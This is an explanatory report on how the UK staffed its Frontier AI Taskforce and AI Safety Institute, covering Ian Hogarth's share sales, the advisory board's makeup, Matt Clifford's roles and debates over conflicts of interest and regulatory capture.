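# How the UK staffed its Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024

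## The Taskforce, the Institute and the safety community

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These structured tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million and, at first, next to no technical staff. Over the following months the Taskforce hired or borrowed people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits that study severe harm from AI. Critics later argued that these recruits brought into a public body the interests of their former employers, or the priorities of a movement called effective altruism. The criticism concerns a fairly small number of people, but they advised ministers on a technology that hardly anyone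 else in government understood.

### From Taskforce to Institute

The unit was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI systems, trained on huge amounts of data, that people can apply to many tasks. In a UK government press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers gave the unit two aims, to seize the opportunities of such models and to make them safe. They said it would copy the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, which had delegated authority to take decisions quickly. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. He had agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

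On 7 September 2023 the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the new name by pointing to the risks at the frontier: a model that approaches human skill at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and one that is good at biology could worsen biological threats. The Taskforce argued that somebody neutral had to test for these risks, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". According to Hogarth, when he arrived in June, the Taskforce's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher.

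The government then hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. As a result, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and ministers decided to put the Taskforce on a longer-term basis, with a larger mission, as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

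DSIT no longer exists. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, divided its work among other ministries. The government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that responsibility for the Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's AI strategy. This new body is unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce.

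The Institute is now much larger than the unit that caused the arguments. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister put its technical staff at over a hundred (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. On 24 October, the government promised an additional £120 million, announced as a lump sum rather than a yearly figure (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

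Two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, run the Institute. They wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that capacity at the end of November. Several people from the first intake still hold senior posts. The Institute's website lists Hogarth as chair and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind in early 2024, as chief scientist. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and rose to chief technology officer and adviser to the Prime Minister. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the Institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

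### A tester without legal powers

The Taskforce was an ordinary part of its ministry, DSIT, despite the talk of a start-up. The closing paragraph of its first progress report sets out the arrangements. DSIT's permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior official, was the accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money. Treasury spending controls applied, and ministers were accountable to Parliament for what the unit did. Everyone the Taskforce appointed would have to follow DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest and, on leaving, the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs that ministers and officials may take after government. Ministers had therefore promised both the speed of the Vaccine Taskforce and the normal rules of the civil service, which are in tension.

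The Institute's formal accountability has not always brought prompt answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of that House of Commons committee, complained to the Institute's director on 7 September 2026 that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

The Institute is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. In January 2025, replying to a Commons committee, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* notes that the government also undertook to put the Institute on a statutory footing. The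 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that no legislative framework for frontier AI safety existed. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

Access therefore depends on the labs' agreement. The labs had offered early or priority access to their models by June 2023, before the Taskforce had a team that could use it, and the Bletchley agreement extended the principle to nine companies. This arrangement has given the Institute access in practice. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models earlier in 2026.

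The Institute's access to models has also failed. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which concludes that the Institute can no longer take it for granted.

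This dependence is a practical reason to recruit from the labs. A body that can only ask for models does better with staff whom the labs know and who understand how the labs work. Such hiring also makes critics uneasy, because the same staff have to report unwelcome findings about companies that are free to stop cooperating.

### The safety community and its money

The safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This means harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. In 2023 few people had tested models for such dangers, and many of those who had were either in this network or at the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the models.

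Several of the safety community's nonprofits were among the partners that the Taskforce announced in September 2023. ARC Evals, renamed METR later that year, had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Center for AI Safety funds and carries out safety research and advises policymakers. The Taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research, a small laboratory in Berkeley that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Partners from outside the safety community included Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm; RAND, a large policy research institute with roots in American defence work; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways of governing technology.

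People move easily between these nonprofits and the labs. Paul Christiano, whom the Taskforce put on its advisory board, ran a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then co-founded the research centre from which ARC Evals came. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of its first investors were also donors to AI safety work. An outsider could reasonably find it hard to separate the companies from the groups that scrutinise them. There are still tensions between them, because an evaluator's job is to find faults in a lab's product, and many in the community want tighter rules than the labs do.

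The community's main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had given grants to Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Taskforce named all three as places where its first researchers had worked. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to the AI lab OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and its own executive director joined OpenAI's board.

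Open Philanthropy developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of them give to malaria prevention or campaign against factory farming. Others reason that a catastrophe would cost so many lives, including future ones, that even slightly reducing its probability is very valuable, and this argument has led many of them to focus on AI. As a result, people often use "effective altruist", "funded by Open Philanthropy" and "worried about catastrophic risk" interchangeably.

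Calling oneself an effective altruist, being paid by an effective-altruist funder and fearing catastrophic risk from AI do not always go together. Many people who call themselves effective altruists have no connection with AI. Some people's salaries are partly paid by an effective-altruist funder, whatever they believe; RAND has taken Open Philanthropy money for work on AI, but most of its staff work on other subjects. Many people also fear catastrophic risk without belonging to the movement or taking its money. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

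The groups overlap, and some of the Taskforce's recruits may well belong to all of them, but each group requires a different kind of evidence. A grant record shows where an organisation got its money, but is weak evidence of what a researcher there believed. A signature on a public statement shows a belief but not a financial tie. Membership of the movement is the hardest to establish, because it has no formal membership list and because the label became an embarrassment after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ruining the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. Someone who avoids the label today may have used it freely in 2021, or may never have accepted it.

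### Four ways to work for a ministry

An outsider can work for a British ministry as a civil servant, a secondee, an appointee or a contractor. The arrangement determines who pays them, who can dismiss them and which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

Civil servants are employees of the state. Departments normally recruit them by open competition on merit, with exceptions for urgent or short-term needs. The Civil Service Code requires them to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's first director, was a civil servant who came from the Prime Minister's office.

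A secondee works temporarily for the ministry while still employed by another organisation, and usually expects to return to it. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce as secondees to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Secondment brings scarce skills into government quickly, but it also gives the secondee two loyalties, which matters little if the home organisation is a university but much more if it sells AI models.

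Ministers can also appoint a chair or an adviser, often part-time, who keeps other work and interests. Hogarth and the outside members of the advisory board are examples. Managing conflicts of interest then depends largely on what these appointees declare and what they agree to sell or stay out of. Some roles don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the progress report announcing this did not specify the legal form of the arrangement.

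Finally, the ministry can buy the work. A contractor is a company, nonprofit or individual that supplies a service for a fee. The ministry can choose a contractor through a competition or make a direct award, which is a contract given to one supplier without a competition. The Taskforce called its early arrangements with outside organisations "partnerships", which doesn't show whether any money was paid. It promised to follow the normal conflict-of-interest and business appointment rules for "all appointments", but a supplier's employee holds no appointment, so any protection against conflicts has to come from the contract.

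### Regulatory capture

Most of the criticism draws on the idea of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it should oversee. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. He argued that an industry has far more at stake in its own regulation than any ordinary voter does, so it works harder to shape the rules and often gets ones that suit it, such as rules that keep competitors out. Capture is easier when officials hope for jobs in the industry or rely on it for information. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a subtler version, cultural capture, in which officials adopt the outlook of people they respect and mix with, without being offered anything.

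The term fits the Institute awkwardly, since it has no rules to relax. But a captured tester could still pick tests that the labs' models pass, soften its findings to keep its access, or advise ministers against legislation. The complaint about effective altruism is different because the Institute does not oversee the safety nonprofits or their funders. If they steered it, they did so by setting its priorities. The two complaints can also imply opposite biases, since a lab would gain from a lenient tester, while many in the safety community would like a strict one.

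A recruit's employment history shows that they had a reason and an opportunity to favour a former employer or a cause. To show capture, a critic also needs to identify a decision, such as a contract, a choice of tests or a piece of advice, that the interested party wanted and that officials without those ties would probably not have made.

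## Ian Hogarth's appointment as chair and the sale of his AI shares

Both of the critics' complaints applied to Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair. He owned shares in companies whose work the Taskforce would examine, and he had argued in print that AI might destroy humanity. Both facts were public when ministers chose him.

Hogarth first became known as a founder of Songkick, a start-up that tells music fans about concerts by artists they follow. He later turned to investing, and in 2021 he set up the venture capital firm Plural with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise, according to City AM. By June 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, Tech Monitor reported. He had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018, and was a visiting professor at University College London. When the UK government announced his appointment, it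 praised his connections across the AI sector and his commercial experience, much of which came from owning stakes in AI companies.

In April 2023, two months before the appointment, the *Financial Times* published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that nobody had built one or could predict when somebody would, but that it might escape human control and make our species obsolete or extinct. He mainly criticised a handful of companies for racing to build it without oversight and without knowing how to do so safely.

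Hogarth wanted governments to step in, and said they could control access to the most powerful computing hardware. He also described an "Island", a highly secure site where experts would do all the work towards God-like AI, with a ban on such work anywhere else until researchers could prove the systems safe. He said he would keep backing start-ups that worked on safety or on narrow uses of AI, but would no longer fund companies that added to the race. His view of the risks was close to the safety community's, but the essay is not evidence that he was an effective altruist or took the movement's money.

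Hogarth drew no salary as chair and kept his job at Plural. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that there was "some definite lunacy, in some ways, in taking an unpaid job" and then selling a lot of valuable shares (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The government got an experienced investor without paying him, but he went on investing in start-ups for a living, so selling his existing shares could only partly resolve his conflicts of interest.

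### What he agreed to

Sarah Munby, permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), dealt with Hogarth's conflicts of interest personally. He told the Lords that the two of them had gone through every investment he had made, identified those within the Taskforce's scope, and agreed on "mitigations", or steps to reduce the conflicts. DSIT later published the main terms in a register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

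| Company | Business in 2023 | In scope? | What he did with the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab, maker of the Claude models | Yes | Sold them |
| Conjecture | London start-up working on AI alignment | Yes | Sold them |
| Lakera | Zurich start-up that protects AI applications from attack | Yes | Sold them |
| Stability AI | London developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal gain from them |
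| Faculty | London AI consultancy | No | Sold them anyway |

Anthropic and Stability AI would have benefited from lenient testing, while Conjecture and Lakera might have gained customers or funding from a government more worried about safety. The agreement dealt with both possible biases by having Hogarth give up the investments.

The first term was that Hogarth would not hold investments directly related to the unit's work. He sold his shares in three of the four companies in scope. He kept shares in the fourth, Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them. DSIT does not explain why he didn't sell these shares or where any gain would go. It could go to a charity or to other investors, for example. It is also unclear whether "gain" means any money from the shares or only a profit above some starting value.

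Officials considered Faculty outside the scope, but Hogarth sold his shares in it too. The sale was prudent because the Taskforce gave Faculty a contract in September 2023. DSIT gives no date for the sale, so the register doesn't show whether he still owned the shares when officials awarded the contract.

The second term required Hogarth to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. That would have covered Faculty if he still held its shares. The third term barred him from passing non-public information he learned as chair to his outside interests, including Plural.

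Plural needed its own rules because Hogarth remained a general partner, one of the people who run the firm and choose its investments. He agreed to stand aside when Plural decided whether to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in such companies, except where he counted as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. He could therefore still profit from an AI company through a fund, as long as his share was small and he did not control the fund's choices. This compromise is common because few investors could otherwise take a public post.

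Hogarth declared other investments to Munby that officials judged outside the scope of the unit's work, and the agreement did not restrict these. His declared directorships include Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical connections for AI data centres. Neither firm builds or tests frontier models, so it was reasonable to leave them out. But Oriole would benefit from a boom in AI, and a reader who considers that a conflict of interest will find the agreement too narrow. The register also covers Hogarth's wife, who runs Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up. Officials judged her own investments out of scope too.

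### Selling at the June 2023 price

Hogarth could not sell all his shares on his first day as chair. Shares in private companies have no public market, and a seller often needs the company's consent or must first offer the shares to existing investors. Until he sold, good news about a company could increase the value of his holding while he chaired the taskforce. DSIT dealt with this by fixing the price he would receive at the shares' value when he became chair in June 2023, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale.

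Suppose Hogarth owned 10,000 shares in an AI company in June 2023, worth £20 each, or £200,000 in total. By February 2024, the company had raised more money and its shares were worth £50 each, making his holding worth £500,000. Under the agreement, he would receive £200,000 for the shares, and the buyer would gain the remaining £300,000. He would keep any profit he had made before June 2023, which he had earned as a private investor.

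Until Hogarth had a firm buyer, the rule kept him from gaining if a company succeeded, but he might still have lost money if it failed. If the same shares had been worth only £12 each in February, the June price would still have entitled him to £200,000, but a buyer would have had to pay £80,000 more than the shares were worth. Without a committed buyer, he would probably have had to take a loss.

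The fixed price mattered more because the published terms required Hogarth to recuse himself only from procurement. The Taskforce's most important business with a lab like Anthropic in 2023 was getting access to its models, which did not involve a purchase. None of the published terms kept him out of those discussions while he still owned the shares. The main protection for the public was that he could not profit if Anthropic's value rose.

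DSIT does not give the sale dates, the buyers or the sums. The dates would show how long Hogarth held each investment while in office. The buyers matter because someone who pays the June price for shares that have since risen pays less than they are worth, and the public might reasonably want to know whether the buyer was a stranger, the company itself or a business associate. There is no evidence that anybody close to Hogarth benefited. The sums would show how large the conflict had been. DSIT also does not explain how it valued shares that had no market price, and it gives two dates for his start as chair, 12 June and 14 June.

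According to Kalaycı (2026), in the Turkish news report *Ian Hogarth, Hisselerini Satarak 10 Milyon Dolar Kaybetti*, Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares in 2023 and cited examples of corruption during the pandemic as one influence on his decision. He told the *New York Times* that selling had been "expensive" but right, and that with a mortgage to pay it "wasn't a trivial decision at all". The interview also appeared in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion.

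Anthropic was worth even more when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, though the shares fell below that price within a week. Hogarth estimates that selling early cost him at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026) in HuffPost Greece. Rishi Sunak, who had appointed Hogarth, later became an adviser to Anthropic.

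The $10 million figure allows a rough guess at what he sold. Anthropic's value rose about 375-fold between early 2023 and the flotation. Each early share rose by less, because the company kept issuing new shares to other investors. If the new shares halved his percentage of the company, a stake that would have been worth $10 million at the flotation was worth a little over $50,000 in early 2023. His figure is a minimum and the halving is only an assumption, so the real stake may have been several times larger. Even so, officials could easily have dismissed a stake of that size as too small to matter, which shows why the size of a holding on the day of appointment is a poor guide to the conflict it creates.

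### The argument over disclosure

DSIT did not publish these terms, so nobody outside the government could assess them in 2023. The government's June press release mentioned the planned sales of shares in companies making foundation models and safety tools, but it did not name the companies or set a deadline. Tech Monitor understood that Hogarth had agreed to sell the shares before becoming chair, but the sales took place after he started.

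At the hearing of 12 September, Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer and the committee's chair, thanked Hogarth for taking on a public role and said that conflicts were inevitable when people moved from industry into government. She asked how he was managing his, particularly with the business that was still investing in start-ups. Hogarth described his review with Munby and the sale of his personal shares, but he did not address Plural or name any of the companies in which he had invested. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, was on the same panel and told the peers that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment.

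Stowell suggested that publishing the steps would protect Hogarth as much as anybody, and said she might write to the Secretary of State to propose it. Hogarth welcomed the idea. He said he and Munby had tried to be "whiter than white". But he added that the companies were commercial organisations, and that the way they were handling the sales was a reason to wait "until it is all done".

Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September to ask for more information. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October, confirming that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures but refusing to publish it, calling it commercially sensitive. She wrote that they had examined his direct and indirect holdings in detail and were "putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". She named no company and did not mention the June 2023 price. Her letter shows that the work was unfinished four months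 into Hogarth's job and less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Munby offered to meet Stowell to discuss the details.

Commercial sensitivity was a fair reason for withholding some details. A buyer who knows that somebody has to sell can hold out for a lower price, and private companies may not want outsiders to know who is trading their shares. This reason is much weaker for the rest of the agreement. Publishing the rules on procurement and Plural's investment decisions would not have affected any prices. Some of the holdings were already public, since the committee could cite Hogarth's own website as evidence of his investments. DSIT later published the company names and the pricing rule without giving any sums, which suggests that it could have released a similar summary as soon as the sales were complete, and parts of it much earlier.

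Stowell wrote to Munby again on 30 November. The committee later cited this letter when it argued that more openness at the start would help people entering public life answer questions about their finances directly and confidently. Its members also discussed the matter privately with Munby.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions in February 2024, in the section on conflicts of interest in *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee noted that Hogarth and his investment firm had invested extensively in businesses directly linked to the policy area he was to lead. It commended him for accepting a financial loss and closer scrutiny, and was reassured by how seriously the government took such issues. It also wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy.

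"No suggestion" is weaker than a finding that there was no link. The committee describes conversations with Hogarth and Munby, but no examination of individual Taskforce decisions. The order of events is some evidence against a link. By the committee's timeline, Sunak announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and DSIT dates Hogarth's term from 12 June at the earliest, so ministers were already moving towards safety when he took office. His investments are also unlikely to explain that shift, because the lab shares among them would not obviously gain from closer government scrutiny. His published opinions are a more plausible influence, but a register of shareholdings can't show whether they had any effect.

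The committee criticised the government for setting no deadline to confirm publicly that the measures were complete, and for saying too little about what kinds of measures they were. The peers warned that even the perception of a conflict could undermine confidence in the government's work on AI. They recommended that, for high-profile AI roles, the government publish more about the types of measures and publicly confirm within six months of the appointment that they were complete. For Hogarth, that deadline would have fallen in December 2023, before the committee reported. In the same report, the peers also warned more broadly about regulatory capture.

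The government released such terms quickly in a more recent case. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Sixteen days later McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, set out the restrictions on him in a letter to a Commons committee. They included a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic while he remained chair. Clifford's case was simpler to disclose because it involved only one company, which was already publicly known, and no unfinished share sales.

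### The register and the end of his term

It is unclear exactly when Hogarth's register first appeared, because the document gives only the date of its latest update, 24 February 2025. The Lords committee checked government pages in January 2024 and still complained of too little public information in its February report, so DSIT probably published the register after that check. Most of the text uses the name AI Safety Institute, which the government dropped in February 2025, so officials probably wrote it before then. On that evidence, the public waited at least seven months after Hogarth's appointment, and possibly as long as 20, to learn what he had agreed to.

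By then he was on a second term. DSIT lists his first term as 18 months, ending on 11 December 2024. The second lasted a further year, to 9 December 2025, and DSIT lists it in two parts because the Institute changed its name. The register records no later extension.

Hogarth nevertheless stayed on. The Star described him as chair in May 2026, and Kalaycı still did so on 20 November. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who had helped set up the Institute, became its director in August 2026. The posts of director and chair are separate, and the Cabinet Office named no new chair when it announced Leung's move in September.

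The register does not show when the government renewed his appointment, for how long, or whether it reviewed the conflict agreement at the time. The companies in scope might well be different today, because the Institute's work has grown since officials drew up the list in June 2023 and Hogarth has remained an investor throughout. City AM reported that he moved Plural's headquarters out of the UK while chairing the Institute. DSIT, the other party to the agreement, has since closed, so the Cabinet Office is now responsible for keeping his declarations up to date.

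## The expert advisory board

Outsiders other than Hogarth also had a say in the Taskforce. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named the first seven members of an expert advisory board. That October, the journalism nonprofit The Citizens asked in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) whether these members had the same duty as Hogarth to deal with conflicts of interest, and how the government had chosen them. The Taskforce had promised that all its appointees would follow DSIT's conflicts policy. It is still unclear how ministers chose the seven.

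Three of the board's seven members were serving national security officials. Anne Keast-Butler directed GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, a former venture capital investor, was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two members were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Paul Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the investor Matt Clifford, who became vice-chair.

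Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) argued that effective altruism's influence and money pervaded frontier AI research, and named members of the board. The board's membership alone is poor evidence that one movement had filled the unit. Four of the seven members held posts in national security or medicine, and the Taskforce's short biographies don't connect them with the safety community.

The board members' careers varied much more than the risks they were likely to talk about. Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers, and both were known for their concern about catastrophic risk. If an official wanted a second opinion from an AI researcher on the board about Christiano's view of how people might lose control of AI, the only choice was Bengio, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The security officials also had reason to focus on severe harm, because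 they already dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Within days, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told Hogarth that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She raised this at the Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 12 September. Hogarth had just cited the Warnock report, which shaped Britain's law on embryo research, as an example of a state understanding a new technology. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience, saying he was 11 weeks into the job and would announce more members.

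Going by the biographies, the board also lacked a lawyer, an economist and anyone who spoke for workers. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce that same week to press for employment laws. The article also quotes Hogarth on the members' "diverse expertise in AI research and national security", which is accurate but covers a narrow range of fields.

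### What the board could do

As far as public documents show, the board could only advise. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the trade association techUK, describes the members' task as sharing evidence-based advice in their own fields. When ministers turned the Taskforce into the Institute, they kept the board and said it would advise the new body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

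Hogarth told the Lords that he wanted to combine his researchers' knowledge of AI with the state's expertise on cyber and biological attacks, and that the board partly reflected this plan. Advisers could help him do this without a vote, and an interested GCHQ director could help whether or not she ever gave formal advice.

After the Bletchley summit, Bengio was also to chair an international report on the science of AI safety, with experts nominated by the 28 countries that had attended and a small secretariat in DSIT. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general in charge of digital technologies, told MPs that the government "got to know" Bengio through the board (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). Clifford told the same hearing that Bengio had seen the urgency and felt able to finish the report in time for the next summit, six months away. DSIT was therefore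 relying on Bengio both to advise its testing unit and to lead a report meant to inform other governments. Two sources of advice that looked separate would partly depend on his judgement, however good it was.

In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its own AI Safety Institute, which had just agreed to develop tests with the British institute. He presumably gave up his seat on the British advisory board, but there seems to have been no announcement.

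The government does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates, so outsiders cannot tell how often it met or whether it changed anything. The government also does not seem to have announced the extra members it promised. Before the change of director in August 2026, the AI Security Institute still mentioned an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders" on its website, but named only Bengio. DSIT published registers of interests for Hogarth and Clifford, but similar registers for Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard are hard to find, if they exist.

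Earlier groups of government AI advisers left more of a record. The official page for the AI Council, which advised ministers before the Taskforce existed, includes terms of reference and meeting minutes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within DSIT, had a board of eight experts whom the government recruited through the standard public appointments process. One member said the board had kept minutes, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

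DSIT closed the Centre's board in September 2023, the same month the Taskforce announced its own. A spokesperson told The Record that DSIT would now draw on a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". Mian later told MPs that the members' terms had ended. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, replied that it was normal to replace them.

The Centre's board had focused on AI already in use, such as software that predicts welfare fraud. Ministers closed it while building up a less transparent board for frontier risks. These decisions are stronger evidence that the government's priorities had changed than the backgrounds of the seven members are, though Sunak's own interest in frontier risks could equally explain them.

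The Taskforce also took advice from people other than the seven announced board members. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists David Dalrymple, a programme director at the government's research funding agency, as an unpaid adviser to the Taskforce and a consultant to Survival and Flourishing, an organisation in the safety community.

### Matt Clifford's several jobs

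More is public about Clifford than about any other member. He co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in those companies, and he chaired ARIA. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, gives dates for most of his other government roles. The last three roles in this table came after Labour defeated the Conservatives in the July 2024 election.

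| Role | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chair of ARIA | 2022 to 6 November 2026 (agreed leaving date) |
| Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 |
| Vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | Announced 7 September 2023 |
| Member of the Institute's advisory board | From 3 November 2023; still listed in February 2025 |
| Lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 |
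| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January to end of July 2025 |
| Managing director of international affairs at Anthropic | From September 2026 |

Clifford appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with Mian on 8 November 2023. He said he had only ever been the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. Friday was his last day, and he would then go "back to private sector life". Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked why he wasn't going to work for the new Institute. He replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He added that he would support the Institute in whatever way it asked, as long as this was consistent with his responsibilities to them.

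By DSIT's dates, Clifford had joined the Institute's advisory board five days before the hearing. Nobody there mentioned this, although Mian described the board to Butler and named Bengio and the head of GCHQ as members. The Taskforce had publicly announced Clifford's seat in September. His answer to Butler may have been accurate, since an advisory seat is not a job. But anyone listening would have thought he was leaving the government's work on AI safety, and the committee missed a chance to ask the board's vice-chair what it did.

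Clifford also told MPs that the summit's approach was not regulatory capture. He said the testing agreement put the burden on a few very large companies, while the government would leave small firms alone unless they built extremely capable general-purpose models. This is a good reply to the worry that big labs want rules that shut out small rivals, but the approach also suited Clifford's interests as an investor in small AI companies. His investments need not explain his view, since a light touch for such firms had been government policy since a March 2023 white paper. Discussion of conflicts of interest tends to focus on ties to the frontier labs, but an adviser can also have a stake in AI policy through investments in smaller companies.

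### What he declared

In September 2023 ARIA published Clifford's directorships and his seat on the Taskforce's board. It also collected details of his personal shareholdings but kept them private. DSIT first published a register of his interests on 10 October 2024. By then he had been on the board for 13 months and had finished his review for the AI action plan.

The February 2025 version lists Clifford's direct investments in about 40 companies. They include Helsing, which develops AI for defence, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power, but no frontier labs. Clifford had money in Plural, Hogarth's investment firm, and shares in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chairs, according to DSIT's register for Hogarth. Neither holding depends directly on how the Institute tests AI models, but a vice-chair may be slower to challenge a chair who invests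 his money. Clifford also declared that a family member worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in the safety community, and had been on secondment to DSIT.

The conditions in Clifford's register apply to his 2025 post as adviser to the new Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. He could make no new investments in AI companies, had to stand aside from every public procurement decision, and could not take part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the post. The register contains no conditions for his seat on the Institute's board.

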